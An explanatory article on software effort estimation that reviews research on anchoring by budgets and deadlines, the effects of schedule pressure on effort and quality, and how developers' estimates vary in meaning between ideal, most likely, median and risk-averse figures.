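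Goswami and Urminsky think people learn from experience that big tasks get long deadlines, and then also infer from a long deadline that a task is big. In their other studies, the effect persisted when people knew the limit was arbitrary, and even when the person doing the task didn't know about the limit and so couldn't have hurried to meet it. Experienced managers showed the effect too. These studies concern how long one person takes, so they don't address team size, but the same inference could easily lead a company to picture a smaller system when it reads "three weeks".

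The deadline result is more telling than the budget result, even though the budget looks more like the customer's number in the seminars, because a short deadline gave companies less reason to lower their estimates. A client who can pay for only 100 hours can't have a system that takes 956, but a client with three weeks can have one that takes 214 hours if two people build it. One could still defend the companies by saying that clients who expect a system within three weeks usually do want something simple.

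### The companies disagreed about everything

The effects look different beside the variation between companies. For each of the five projects, which the researchers gave code names, the table shows the lowest and highest estimates, the median, and the two quartiles. (A quarter of the companies estimated less than the lower quartile, and a quarter estimated more than the upper one.)

| Project | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
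| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RDinner | 45 | 119 | 190 | 339 | 1,320 |
| DocAssist (page layout) | 61 | 186 | 330 | 438 | 1,200 |
| AA | 160 | 316 | 509 | 715 | 2,280 |
| DES (short deadline) | 17 | 134 | 192 | 347 | 1,160 |
| IMWOS (low budget) | 240 | 649 | 895 | 1,316 | 3,371 |

For the project with the short deadline, the highest estimate was 68 times the lowest. Such extremes could come from a misread specification, but the middle half of the companies also disagreed widely, with an upper quartile at least twice the lower one in every project. By comparison, the median estimate was 1.3 times as high without the low budget as with it, and 1.5 times as high without the short deadline as with it.

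If we picked one company at random from those that saw the low budget and one from those that didn't, the company that saw the budget would give the lower estimate about 65% of the time, under the same bell-curve assumption as before. If the budget had no effect, the figure would be 50%. A client who received a single estimate would learn very little from it about whether the budget had influenced the company, because the estimate would depend more on which company the client asked than on whether that company had seen the budget.

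Some of this variation is probably legitimate. Companies work at different speeds, and they may have had different ideas about how polished the system should be. The experiment can't separate these differences from error.

The variation also made it hard to establish an effect of the budget. The researchers would have needed about 56 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 24% cut at the usual significance level. At $1,500 per company, that would have cost around $168,000.

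The influence of a budget or deadline still matters. If a client averages many estimates, the high and low ones tend to cancel out. But if every company has read the same low budget, all of the estimates may be too low, and collecting more of them won't help.

### What was missing from the assignment

These companies had no contract to win, so they had little reason to lower their estimates on purpose. Some may have wanted to please a paying client or hoped for other work later, but the estimates more likely dropped because of influence that nobody noticed. The researchers couldn't observe this directly.

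In real bidding, a published budget can both anchor bidders' estimates and give them a reason to bid low. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a Norwegian public agency that invited bids for a software project and announced an initial budget of €25 million, based on an informal dialogue with the market. Most bids came in close to that figure. The actual cost was around €80 million, and the agency eventually cancelled the project, although it later restarted it and got a good system. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen present this as a case of anchoring, and it may well be. But a bidder who privately expected €80 million would also have had a reason to bid near €25 million, since the client had just announced what it hoped to pay. It's impossible to tell from the bids alone whether the budget changed what bidders expected the project to cost or only what they chose to bid.

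The experiment also had no manager who could reject an estimate and ask for a lower one. The companies read a budget or a deadline once, in a document, and sent back their figures. Employees often hear about a target repeatedly, from somebody who decides their pay. This would probably lower estimates by more than 24% or 34%, but the experiment provides no evidence either way.

As in the seminars, nobody built the systems, so the estimates can't be compared with actual effort. If the systems had been built, a company that promised 724 hours might have left out features or worked faster than one that promised 956, so each could have come close to its own estimate.

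## Whether a low number shortens the work or only the forecast

Some managers defend tight targets by arguing that people work faster towards a difficult goal. If they are right, a low target shortens the work as well as the forecast.

### The case for tight targets

The argument for a low estimate usually starts from Parkinson's law, which holds that work expands to fill the time available. Construx (2023), a software training company, gives the example of a developer who has five days for a four-day task and takes all five. A developer with a spare day can tidy the code, add an option that nobody requested, or spend too long on an odd bug. If this happens on every task, the project gains nothing from tasks that could have finished early and still loses time on those that run late.

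A manager can accept this argument without believing that the target is a good forecast. Suppose a team would use 120 man-months without a target, and 108 with a target of 100. The project overruns its target by 8%, but the company saves 12 man-months. An overrun therefore doesn't refute the case for tight targets, which depends on how much effort the team would have used without one. If the team uses 120 man-months either way, the target has changed only the forecast, and the company has a 20% overrun to explain to its client.

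Some psychology supports managers who apply pressure. Simula's *Hva skjer når budsjett eller leveransedato presses?*, a Norwegian column on what happens when budgets or delivery dates come under pressure, describes the Yerkes–Dodson law, first published in 1908. On fairly complicated tasks, performance improves with pressure up to a point and then declines. On simple, well-practised tasks it tends to keep improving, while on some very complex ones it gets worse almost immediately. Much software work is probably fairly complicated, so a little pressure should help.

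Developers who care about quality but fear for their careers may take shortcuts to meet a deadline. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) uses a mathematical model to show that adding slack to deadlines doesn't always preserve quality. *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003) explains that when most colleagues miss their deadlines, a developer feels less obliged to meet one and takes the time to do the job properly. The best policy in Austin's model is therefore to set deadlines that few people can regularly meet.

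This defence of tight deadlines works because developers stop taking the deadlines seriously, so it won't help a manager who wants people to hurry.

### Three minutes or twenty

To test whether a low number speeds up work, researchers have to give people different numbers for the same job and then have them do it. Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019) did this in *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, with 93 people in a university laboratory in Sydney. Their average age was about 21. The job was to judge whether statements comparing two-digit numbers, such as 47 > 52, were true, until they had given 400 correct answers. Participants completed three rounds, each time estimating how long the job would take and then doing it.

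Before the first round only, one group answered whether the job would take less or more than 3 minutes, another group answered the same question about 20 minutes, and a control group got no question. Participants earned up to 4.50 Australian dollars per round for an accurate estimate, losing five cents for each second of error. They also earned about the same amount for working quickly and making few mistakes.

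| Number in the question | People | Mean estimate in rounds 1, 2 and 3 (seconds) | Mean actual time in rounds 1, 2 and 3 (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 minutes | 31 | 393, 472, 520 | 751, 646, 631 |
| None | 27 | 577, 634, 608 | 741, 655, 612 |
| 20 minutes | 35 | 868, 809, 775 | 791, 672, 659 |

In the first round, the low number reduced the average estimate by 184 seconds compared with the control group, but the average working time was 10 seconds longer. The high number raised the average estimate by 291 seconds, and the average working time was 50 seconds longer. None of the differences in working time was statistically significant in any round, and the groups made similar numbers of mistakes.

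Lorko and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by König (2005) with the same pattern. People who considered whether they could answer questions from a commercial catalogue in 30 minutes gave lower time estimates than people who considered whether 90 minutes would be enough, but both groups took about the same time.

The effect of the low number faded. By the third round, the 3-minute group's estimates were 88 seconds below the control group's, no longer a significant difference (p = 0.10), while the 20-minute group's were still 167 seconds above (p = 0.03). Lorko and colleagues are cautious about this contrast because practice made everyone faster, which brought the true time closer to 3 minutes and further from 20.

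Practice also explains much of the low group's apparent learning. Its average underestimate shrank from 358 seconds to 110, with about half of the drop coming from higher estimates and half from faster work. Even in the third round, its estimates were significantly below its actual times.

After the last round, participants said how long they thought it had taken. On average, the 3-minute group remembered 493 seconds but had taken 607, while the 20-minute group remembered 793 but had taken 656. The control group's average recollection was almost exactly right. These figures leave out ten people who gave implausibly short answers of 6 to 30 seconds. One participant in the 3-minute group estimated 150, 180 and 180 seconds for the three rounds and remembered 200 for the last, but took about 600 each time.

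This could make a bad estimate hard to correct in a company that keeps no record of hours. A developer who underestimated a job might later remember it as shorter than it was and give another low estimate for the next one. Lorko and colleagues suggest that people's own first estimates can have a similar effect. In the control group, the half who started with lower estimates kept giving lower estimates than the rest, though both halves worked equally fast. This evidence is weaker because nobody assigned the first estimates at random, and some people may simply have a lasting belief that they are quick.

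### Why this doesn't settle the argument

The researchers hid the clocks on participants' computer screens and banned watches and phones so that people couldn't match their pace to their estimates. The experiment therefore shows that a low number didn't speed up people who couldn't tell whether they were behind, whereas software teams usually can tell.

Everyone also earned more for working faster, whatever number they had seen, so they may have had little slack to cut in response to a low number. The 3-minute figure appeared in a question and was never anybody's target. Meeting it would have required a correct answer every 0.45 seconds, about four times the speed people managed.

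The groups were small, so a useful gain could have gone undetected. A rough 95% confidence interval for the low number's effect on first-round working time runs from a cut of about 14% to an increase of about 17%. A manager who hopes for a 10% improvement from a tight target could still be right. But the low number cut the average estimate by 32%, and working time clearly didn't fall by nearly that much.

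### Paying people to hit their own estimates

In a later experiment, *Hidden inefficiency*, Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2022) had 198 people work through five grids of 100 cells, ticking every letter S and leaving every number 5 alone. A grid counted as finished only when it was entirely correct, so nobody could save time by doing worse work. These participants could see the elapsed time after each grid and whenever they clicked a button.

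The groups worked under four pay schemes. Accuracy pay started at 20 dollars and fell by ten cents for every second between the estimate and the actual time. Speed pay was 3,000 dollars divided by the number of seconds taken, so finishing in 300 seconds earned 10 dollars and finishing in 360 earned 8.33. Two groups alternated between accuracy pay alone and accuracy pay plus speed pay. A third group received speed pay plus a fixed 10 dollars, and a fourth received a flat 20 dollars.

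People paid only for accurate estimates have a reason to name a comfortable time, work normally and wait until that time to submit. If they are also paid for speed, they lose money by waiting. Over all three rounds, people paid only for accuracy estimated about 51 seconds (roughly 16%) more than people paid for both, and took about 24 seconds (roughly 7%) longer. The two groups' estimates were equally accurate, and they submitted similar numbers of incorrect grids.

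The third round, after everyone had practised, shows where the extra time went:

| Pay in round 3 | Mean estimate (seconds) | Mean actual time (seconds) | Average for each of the first four grids | Last grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy only | 329 | 343 | 61 | 99 |
| Accuracy and speed | 318 | 312 | 58 | 80 |
| Speed only | 277 | 286 | 56 | 63 |
| Flat fee | 373 | 319 | 62 | 70 |

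People worked at nearly the same pace through the first four grids, whatever their pay. Those with accuracy pay alone then took 38 seconds longer over the last grid than over a typical earlier one, while the two groups without accuracy pay took 7 or 8 seconds longer. The group with accuracy pay alone also checked the time much more often. One participant regretted being realistic in the first round and wrote that it would have been better to "put in a big estimate and finish it slowly".

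So estimates can affect how long work takes, and Parkinson's law describes these people fairly well. It doesn't describe the people on a flat fee, who gave themselves 373 seconds on average and finished in 319, though they gained nothing by finishing early and couldn't leave before everyone else was done. In Goswami and Urminsky's jigsaw experiment, too, people were hardly slower with a 15-minute limit than with a 5-minute one. A generous allowance seems to lengthen simple work mainly when people gain something by using it up.

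Rewarding on-time delivery can create the slack that a company's tight targets are supposed to remove. The effects in this experiment are probably on the low side, because it penalized finishing early as much as finishing late. A company usually punishes lateness more, which makes a high estimate safer. Some participants also held back from padding their estimates because it felt dishonest. Lorko had earlier managed projects at a large corporation, where contractors usually delivered exactly at the agreed milestones, especially if they had no local competition, and nobody could check how much of that time they had needed.

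Lorko and colleagues recommend adding pay for speed. They cite Lewis and Bajari's analysis of highway construction in California, where contracts that rewarded early completion led to faster work of the same quality. Such pay costs money, but it lets a client encourage speed without asking anyone to lower a forecast. In the grid experiment, the group paid only for speed was the fastest of the four but also tended to underestimate. A company that pays only for speed should therefore expect its forecasts to be somewhat low.

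### Cuts to real schedules and budgets

The laboratory jobs took minutes and involved one person. Nan and colleagues studied real software projects at an information technology firm with a turnover of about $1 billion a year, using data from 1984 to 1994. They measured pressure as the share of the team's own estimate that management removed:

pressure = (team's estimated time − time management allowed) / team's estimated time

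They expected a U-shaped curve, with projects taking longest under very low or very high pressure. To look for one, they fitted an equation of the form

time = a + b × pressure + c × pressure²

where time means calendar days adjusted for the size of the software. The equation also allowed for its complexity, its quality and the maturity of the firm's development process. If c is positive, the curve has its lowest point at a pressure of −b/2c. The estimated lowest point was a pressure of 0.55 for calendar time and 0.74 for effort.

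Read literally, this means that a manager whose team asks for 12 months should allow 5.4 months to finish soonest, and about 3 to use the least effort. This is hard to believe. In COCOMO, a well-known model for estimating software effort, any schedule shorter than the normal one adds effort. The sample was also small, and Nan and colleagues found no significant curve for effort with one of the two statistical methods they tried. In a small sample, only large estimated effects can reach significance, so those that do will tend to be exaggerated. This weakens their argument that finding significant effects in so few projects means the effects must be strong.

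The more useful study, *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time* (Nan and Harter, 2009), separates cuts to the budget from cuts to the delivery date. According to Simula, it covers 66 projects, all estimated from function points, which measure how much a system does for its users. Using one method throughout should reduce the risk that some teams padded their estimates more than others.

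Budget pressure had the expected U-shaped relationship with both effort and calendar time. According to Simula, cutting the budget by up to about 10% was associated with less effort and faster delivery, while cuts between 10% and 25% brought no further gain. Above 25%, performance declined increasingly steeply. Pressure on the delivery date had no measurable effect on effort or calendar time.

This is the best evidence for tight targets, but it supports only slightly tight ones. For a project with a realistic estimate of 120 man-months, a budget of 108 might help, while anything below 90, a cut of more than 25%, would probably do harm. In the field experiment, the budget lowered the companies' estimates by 24% and the deadline lowered them by 34%. If the companies had planned real projects on those estimates, the first cut would have been at the edge of the harmful range and the second well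 inside it.

The thresholds also don't show how much of a cut the teams absorbed. A low number can shorten the work a little and still be a bad forecast. If a 10% cut saves 4% of the effort, the company is better off, but the project still overruns its budget by almost 7%.

Clients and managers don't choose their cuts at random, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A manager may trim 10% from a project that is obviously going well, while a client who insists on a 30% cut may be difficult in other ways that take up time. It is also unclear why the results differ for budgets and delivery dates. Nan and Harter suggest that clients' involvement in development reduced any benefit of tight dates. Simula reports that they attribute the lack of harm from very tight dates to project managers' responses, such as bringing in more people. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers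 looked for them only after the result had surprised them.

Mountain Goat Software's *Time Pressure Improves Productivity & Quality…Up to a Point*, an article for managers, describes Nan and Harter's work as showing that schedule pressure of up to 20% helps. Simula's version is more believable because the abstract of the 2009 study reports the curve for budgets, not schedules.

### What pressure does to quality

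Programmers can save time by testing less or ignoring awkward cases, neither of which shows up in a count of hours. Mountain Goat Software describes an experiment in which Magne Jørgensen and Dag Sjøberg gave programmers a schedule 40% shorter than their earlier work suggested they needed. The programmers introduced significantly more defects. Jørgensen and Sjøberg probably reported this experiment in *Impact of Effort Estimates on Software Project Work* (2001).

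The result matters because a low number changed how people worked. Lorko's participants could not change their work in this way, since mistakes cost them money in the first experiment and the software rejected incorrect grids in the second. A programmer who is running late, however, can usually hand over something that seems to work.

Nan and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect of schedule pressure on quality, but their small sample could easily have hidden one. They also measured quality as lines of code per defect found in system and acceptance testing, so a team that rushed its system testing would find fewer defects and appear to have written better software.

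The 2009 study has a different limitation. It adjusts for quality when it relates budget pressure to effort, so it compares projects as if their quality were the same. This is sensible for measuring productivity, but if some teams met a reduced budget by delivering worse software, the adjustment would hide the drop in quality.

Low estimates can also damage quality before anyone feels rushed, so this harm doesn't depend on how developers react to pressure. A Construx poster says that a company with a low estimate assigns too few people and allows too little time for early work such as requirements and design. The resulting mistakes cause defects, which increase the cost and delay the project. The poster offers this as practical advice, without data.

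Managers make trade-offs to meet the goals they are given. In *The Impact of Goals on Software Project Management*, Abdel-Hamid, Sengupta and Swett (1999) had people play software project managers in a simulation game. One group aimed for low cost and timely delivery, the other for high quality and timely delivery. The cost group made smaller budget increases and was more willing to let the completion date slip. The quality group hired more people in the later stages and assigned a larger share of them to quality assurance.

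One group aimed for lower cost and the other for higher quality, and each achieved its aim. Real people made the decisions, but a computer model generated the costs and defects, so the experiment is better evidence about managers than about programmers. It suggests that a manager with a hard cost target will protect the budget at the expense of something else. In this game that was partly the schedule, even though both groups also aimed to deliver on time.

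### When the work follows the estimate

An estimate is self-fulfilling if people adjust the work to fit it. They can reduce the work to fit a low estimate by leaving out features or testing less, or extend it to fit a high one by polishing and waiting. Either way, the actual effort comes out close to the estimate, which makes the estimator look skilful.

This makes accuracy a poor measure of how good an estimate was. In the last round of the grid experiment, people with accuracy pay alone missed their estimates by 25 seconds on average, compared with 58 for people with speed pay alone. A company that judged its estimators by their errors would prefer the accuracy group, which took 57 seconds longer to do the same work.

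It also affects the records that companies use for later estimates. In the number-comparison experiment, the average time from the previous round predicted a person's next time better than that person's own estimate did in 69% of cases. Past times were a good guide there because the estimates had hardly influenced them. If people slow down to fill a padded estimate, their timesheets will include the padding. If they cut corners to meet a low one, the timesheets will show too few hours because they leave out the repairs. Abdel-Hamid has argued that raw results from past projects are not necessarily the most reliable benchmark for new estimates.

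## Ideal and risk-averse estimates taken for one another

A manager who mistakes an ideal estimate for a risk-averse one will promise too low an effort figure, even if the estimate was sound and no budget or deadline influenced it.

### Four honest answers about one task

The harm depends on how far apart the different kinds of estimate are. Suppose the effort for a task follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the effort follows a bell curve. A lognormal distribution has a long upper tail and no values below zero, and it fits most working times reasonably well, according to *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018).

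Let the median be 100 hours and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.4, so that about two-thirds of such tasks take between 67 and 149 hours. The effort that has a given chance of being enough is then

effort = 100 × e^(0.4z)

where z comes from a table of the bell curve. It is −1.28 for a 10% chance and 1.04 for an 85% chance. The most likely effort, at the peak of the distribution, is 100 × e^(−0.4²).

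| What the estimator means | Hours | Chance that the task takes longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal (here the P10) | 60 | 90% |
| Most likely | 85 | 66% |
| Median | 100 | 50% |
| Risk-averse (here the P85) | 151 | 15% |

A developer with these beliefs could honestly give any of the four figures. A manager who wants the P85 but mistakes the 60-hour figure for it will allow 91 hours too few.

Mistaking a risk-averse estimate for an ideal one also costs money. A manager who thinks all developers are optimists might add 50% to an estimate of 151 hours and quote 227. The task has only a 2% chance of taking that long, and the client may well go elsewhere. If one developer says 60 hours and another says 151, the manager could also conclude that the first works two and a half times as fast, although both have the same expectations of the task.

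### What 42 companies meant

Jørgensen paid 42 software companies, mostly in Russia, Ukraine, Romania and India, to estimate the same two projects: a fairly simple web application and a much more complex inventory management system. They spent about a working day on each estimate and knew they wouldn't get the development work. Jørgensen asked how much effort they would need, without saying what kind of estimate he wanted.

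He then used the companies' uncertainty to work out what they had meant by their estimates. Each company gave the probability of seven outcomes, ranging from less than half of its estimate to more than twice as much. The probabilities of the outcomes above the estimate add up to the chance the company gave itself of exceeding it.

| Kind of estimate | Company's own chance of exceeding it | Complex project | Simple project |
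| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 81–100% | 36% of companies | 28% of companies |
| Most likely | 61–80% | 23% | 27% |
| Median | 41–60% | 28% | 24% |
| Risk-averse | 40% or less | 13% | 21% |

On the complex project, more than a third of the companies thought they would very probably exceed the estimate they had just produced, while about one in eight thought they probably wouldn't. 23% saw more than a 40% chance of using at least a quarter more effort than estimated.

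Ideal estimates were more common for the complex project, which Jørgensen takes as a sign that the same company could mean different things on different projects. Greater uncertainty may partly explain the difference. In a lognormal distribution, the chance of exceeding the most likely effort grows with the spread. It is 66% in the example above and would be 76% if the standard deviation of the logarithm were 0.7. But it passes 80% only when the P90 is at least about three times the median, so most of the companies in the top band probably gave estimates below the most likely effort.

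Only six companies wrote anything that let Jørgensen tell which of the four kinds of estimate they had given. Four had given the median and two the most likely effort. A seventh company said that it had estimated the mean. All seven descriptions matched the companies' probabilities. None of the companies with an ideal estimate described it as one, although a client would most need to be warned about those estimates.

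### What 423 developers meant

In his other study, Jørgensen asked 423 developers from 14 companies in Romania, Ukraine and Poland to estimate four software tasks and then choose the description closest to what they had meant by an estimate. Few of these companies had taken part in the earlier study. He counted two of the answers as ideal: effort given "almost no problems" and effort given "no major problems".

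The table shows the answers of all the developers, and of those in the five companies with at least 20 participants.

| Meaning | All (423) | Company A (20) | B (79) | C (32) | D (166) | E (21) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 37% | 50% | 34% | 38% | 35% | 24% |
| Most likely | 27% | 30% | 29% | 13% | 31% | 33% |
| Median | 5% | 10% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Risk-averse | 9% | 0% | 8% | 6% | 8% | 19% |
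| Unknown or other | 22% | 10% | 25% | 37% | 20% | 19% |

No company had a shared meaning for "estimate". A project manager at company D who collected estimates from ten colleagues could expect three or four ideal figures, about three most likely ones, perhaps one median or risk-averse one, and two from people who meant something else or couldn't say what they meant. The total would have no clear meaning. Jørgensen asked two Norwegian companies the same questions and got very similar answers.

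This variety would do little harm if people explained their figures. The developers were asked how often they did so when giving an estimate to someone such as a project manager, and 43% answered "always", 36% "sometimes", 17% "seldom" and 3% "never". Jørgensen suspects that some of them gave the answer they thought was correct. Only seven of the 42 companies had explained their figures in writing. According to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, people who receive estimates rarely ask for an explanation.

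Everyday language adds to the confusion between estimates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite research by Teigen and Filkuková (2013) on statements such as "it can be finished in five days". Speakers tend to mean an extreme outcome, here perhaps the best case, but listeners tend to take it as a likely one.

Developers also have a reason to keep quiet about uncertainty. In an experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, software professionals compared four imaginary developers. One said a job would take between 500 and 1,500 hours, and 55% ranked that developer as the least competent. At least 70% ranked first a developer who said 900 to 1,100 hours, although the narrower range was less likely to be right.

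### The same vagueness in textbooks

Software professionals are unlikely to have learned a standard meaning of "effort estimate" from their books. In *Software effort estimation terminology*, Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005) reviewed eight books that universities used in their courses or that sold well on Amazon, and 23 research papers about the accuracy of estimates in real projects. Only one book, McConnell's *Rapid Development*, and two of the papers defined the term or at least distinguished consistently between the most likely effort, the budget and the price.

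These judgements were partly subjective, and Jørgensen had written one of the two papers that passed. But only three of the 31 texts passed, so other reviewers would probably have reached much the same conclusion.

In another version of the review, Grimstad and colleagues quote a textbook by Ian Sommerville, which advises readers to "estimate as if nothing will go wrong then increase that estimate" to cover the problems they anticipate. Readers may then add more for problems they can't anticipate. This is reasonable advice, but a reader who follows it will have three figures for one project and could call any of them the estimate.

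### Did the developers know what they had meant?

The 423 developers chose a definition only after estimating. In his slides, Jørgensen describes their answers as interpretations "claimed in hindsight". Perhaps many had written down a number that felt right and then picked whichever description sounded sensible.

The developers didn't pick entirely at random. Two of the seven possible answers counted as ideal, so blind guessing would have put about 29% of the developers in the ideal group, where the actual share was 37%. It would have put 14% in each of the most likely, median and risk-averse groups, where the actual shares were 27%, 5% and 9%. But the wording of the answers could have steered developers who were guessing. "Most likely" is an everyday phrase, while the median was described in a long sentence about being just as likely to use more effort as less. The ideal group may also be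 too large, because a job with "no major problems" could be fairly ordinary.

Nobody in the study of 42 companies had to choose a definition, but the results depend on the companies' estimates of probability, which people are bad at making. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which people gave a minimum and a maximum effort that they were 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% sure would include the actual effort. The ranges were about equally wide whatever the percentage. Jørgensen instead gave the companies the ranges and asked for the probabilities, which tends to produce more realistic answers, at least for wide ranges. Even so, a company that put its chance of an overrun at 85% might have said 65% on another day.

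Two very different methods both showed that estimates vary widely in meaning, with ideal estimates the largest group, so the spread is probably real. The exact shares are much less certain. For example, about a quarter of the companies appeared to have given a median, compared with only one in twenty developers.

Jørgensen answers the objection by saying that the problem may be even larger if the developers were guessing, because people can't communicate a meaning they don't know themselves. He is right about communication, but the objection also concerns whether the estimates were any good. A developer who works out an ideal figure of 60 hours, knowing that the job will probably take longer, has made no mistake, and the manager only has to ask what the figure means. Agile teams that estimate in "ideal days" produce such figures on purpose.

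It is different if the developer meant 60 as a realistic figure and noticed only when reading the list of definitions that it assumed no problems. That developer has underestimated the job and will answer 60 again if a manager asks for the most likely effort.

Comparing the estimates themselves would be one way to tell these cases apart. If the developers knew what they meant, those with risk-averse estimates should have given clearly higher figures for the same tasks than those with ideal ones. Jørgensen doesn't report this comparison, but he has tested in another way whether developers assume ideal conditions when trying to be realistic.

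### Asking for the ideal figure first

Jørgensen (2011) reports three experiments on this in *Contrasting Ideal and Realistic Conditions*. In the first, 53 developers at a seminar estimated the effort to build a small trade-fair program that would ask visitors around ten questions and recommend jogging shoes. One group estimated the most likely effort straight away. The other group first estimated the effort under ideal conditions, with full concentration and no disturbances, then read a reminder that such conditions are rare, and then estimated the most likely effort. Jørgensen left out 11 people who thought they didn't know enough about this kind of software.

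The median estimate of the most likely effort was 51 hours in the group that estimated it directly and 105 hours in the group that estimated the ideal effort first. A company with long experience of similar programs had earlier estimated about 100 hours. But the groups had only 20 and 22 members, their estimates varied widely, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.1 in a one-tailed test).

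The developers' second answers give stronger evidence. Those who estimated the most likely effort first and the ideal effort second lowered their figure by a median of only 10 hours, and a quarter of them didn't lower it at all. Those who answered in the reverse order all raised their figure, by a median of 35 hours. The difference between the two changes was significant (p = 0.004).

Jørgensen thinks the developers who kept their figure had realised that their "most likely" effort was an ideal one. This is plausible, but some may just have been reluctant to change an answer given a minute earlier. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because only the group that started with the ideal effort read that the two figures seldom agree.

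The 54-hour gap between the groups may also exaggerate the benefit of the method. If people typically added 35 hours and ended at 105, they must have started from an ideal estimate of roughly 70, which is more than the 51 hours the other group considered realistic. Assuming ideal conditions could explain a "realistic" estimate as low as 70 hours, but not one of 51. Either the groups differed by chance, or imagining the ideal case made people think more carefully about the work.

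The second experiment used a job that the researchers could easily do themselves. At two other seminars, 98 developers estimated how long it would take to make 25 photocopies of the first 113 pages of a textbook, punch holes in them and put them in ring binders. This time a third group first estimated the minimum effort, which Jørgensen defined as a figure with only a 5% chance of being too high.

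| First question | People | Median first answer (minutes) | Median estimate of most likely effort (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely effort | 34 | 75 | 75 |
| Ideal effort | 34 | 83 | 120 |
| Minimum effort | 30 | 50 | 63 |

The researchers took about 140 minutes to do the job, with only minor problems. Asking for the ideal effort first again gave higher and more realistic estimates than asking directly, and this time the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01, one-tailed).

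The direct estimate of 75 minutes was very optimistic. With two book pages on each sheet, the job needs about 57 sheets per copy, or 1,425 in all. At the speed of the researchers' machine, 20 pages a minute, the copying alone takes 71 minutes. That leaves four minutes for turning pages, punching holes and filling binders. People could do some of this while the machine runs, and the estimators may have pictured a faster one, but 75 minutes still looks like an estimate that assumes everything goes right.

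For the last experiment, managers at a Polish company picked 21 competent developers, who estimated the user stories for a real system over three days. Each day, seven developers estimated the most likely effort directly, seven estimated the ideal effort first and then the most likely effort, and seven used a different method. The medians for the three days add up to 403 hours for the direct estimates, 334 for the ideal estimates and 520 for the most likely estimates that followed them. Highly experienced developers had built the system in about 600 hours.

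With so few people, none of the three daily differences came close to significance (p = 0.85, 0.66 and 0.48). Jørgensen combines all three experiments and gets a p-value of 0.0022, but the first two alone gave 0.0026, so the Polish developers added almost nothing to the evidence. Most of the statistical evidence therefore comes from the photocopying. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen later wrote that the method had raised software professionals' predictions by 30% and made them more realistic. They were apparently referring to the Polish result, but they didn't mention that it could easily be due to chance.

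Jørgensen regards any median estimate below 600 hours as probably too low. This seems slightly unfair, because he had asked for the most likely effort, which should lie below the median outcome. If 600 hours was a typical result and the uncertainty was the same as in the lognormal example, the correct answer was about 510 hours, so 520 was almost exactly right and 403 was about a fifth too low.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an unpublished study with a similar result. Each day for a week, students predicted how long a Sudoku puzzle would take them, tried to solve it and then learned their actual time. Over the first five days, one student gave up on the second puzzle and took 18 to 27 minutes on each of the other four, but kept predicting 16 to 18 minutes for the next. After finishing one in 15 minutes, the student predicted 13 for the next. Many of the others also seemed to treat their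 best performance as the one to expect.

Together, these results make it fairly likely that many people who try to give a realistic estimate give something close to an ideal one. Asking for the ideal estimate first is an easy and promising remedy, but Jørgensen had not tested it in ordinary projects.

### Why a minimum didn't work

Many companies already ask for a minimum and a maximum along with the estimate, so it would be convenient if the minimum had the same effect as the ideal figure. In the photocopying experiment it didn't. The people who started with a minimum gave a median estimate of 63 minutes, slightly lower than the 75 minutes of those who went straight to the most likely effort. (This difference was not significant.)

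The size of the final adjustment doesn't explain this. People typically raised their first figure by about a third, whether they had started with the ideal or the minimum effort. The ideal group added more minutes (a median of 30, compared with 18), mainly because it started from 83 minutes instead of 50.

Jørgensen suggests that people estimate the minimum effort by first thinking of the most likely effort and then reducing it. Someone who first thinks of 75 minutes might cut it to 50. When then asked for the most likely effort, this person adds a third and arrives at 67 minutes, close to the original figure, without ever considering what might go wrong.

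The ideal question seems to work differently because it describes a situation. To estimate the work "without disturbance" and with no problems, people have to picture themselves doing it, and the description reminds them that disturbances and problems exist. Jørgensen adds that people remember past jobs as events, not as a distribution of working times, so they can't draw on memory when asked for a figure with a 5% chance of being too high. This would also explain why people give equally wide ranges whether they are supposed to be 50% or 99% sure.

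Nobody observed how the participants reached their figures, so these explanations are guesses, though reasonable ones. But an earlier study that Jørgensen cites (Byram, 1997) also found that starting with a very optimistic estimate defined by a probability didn't change people's best guess.

### Adding up ideal figures

Mistaking ideal figures for safe ones is more dangerous when a project has many tasks, as projects usually do. Ten independent tasks like the one in the lognormal example would each have a median of 100 hours but an average of about 108, because of the long upper tail, so the expected total would be 1,083 hours.

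| Estimate for each task | Sum for ten tasks | Chance that the project takes longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal, 60 hours | about 600 | Over 99.9% |
| Most likely, 85 hours | 852 | About 95% |
| Median, 100 hours | 1,000 | About 70% |
| Risk-averse, 151 hours | 1,514 | Under 1% |

Each task has a 10% chance of staying within its ideal figure. For the project to stay within 600 hours, nearly all ten tasks would have to go unusually well, which practically never happens. The sum of the ten risk-averse figures, on the other hand, is too high. A project total of about 1,230 hours would have a 15% chance of being too low, and the sum is nearly 300 hours more than that.

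Real tasks are seldom independent. If the same inexperienced team does all of them, every task may take longer than usual. In the extreme case where the effort for all ten tasks rises and falls together, the chance of exceeding 600 hours is only 90%, but the expected total is still 1,083 hours. Whether or not the tasks are independent, a company that plans on the ideal figures will on average use about 80% more effort than it planned.

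Jørgensen's slides contain a similar example with most likely estimates. Ten user stories will most likely take 10 hours each, and five supporting activities, such as administration and testing, will most likely take 20% of the story effort each. Adding these estimates gives 200 hours. When Jørgensen combined the full distributions, the median total was 284 hours, and 220 hours had only a 10% chance of being enough.

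### When an overrun doesn't mean a bad estimate

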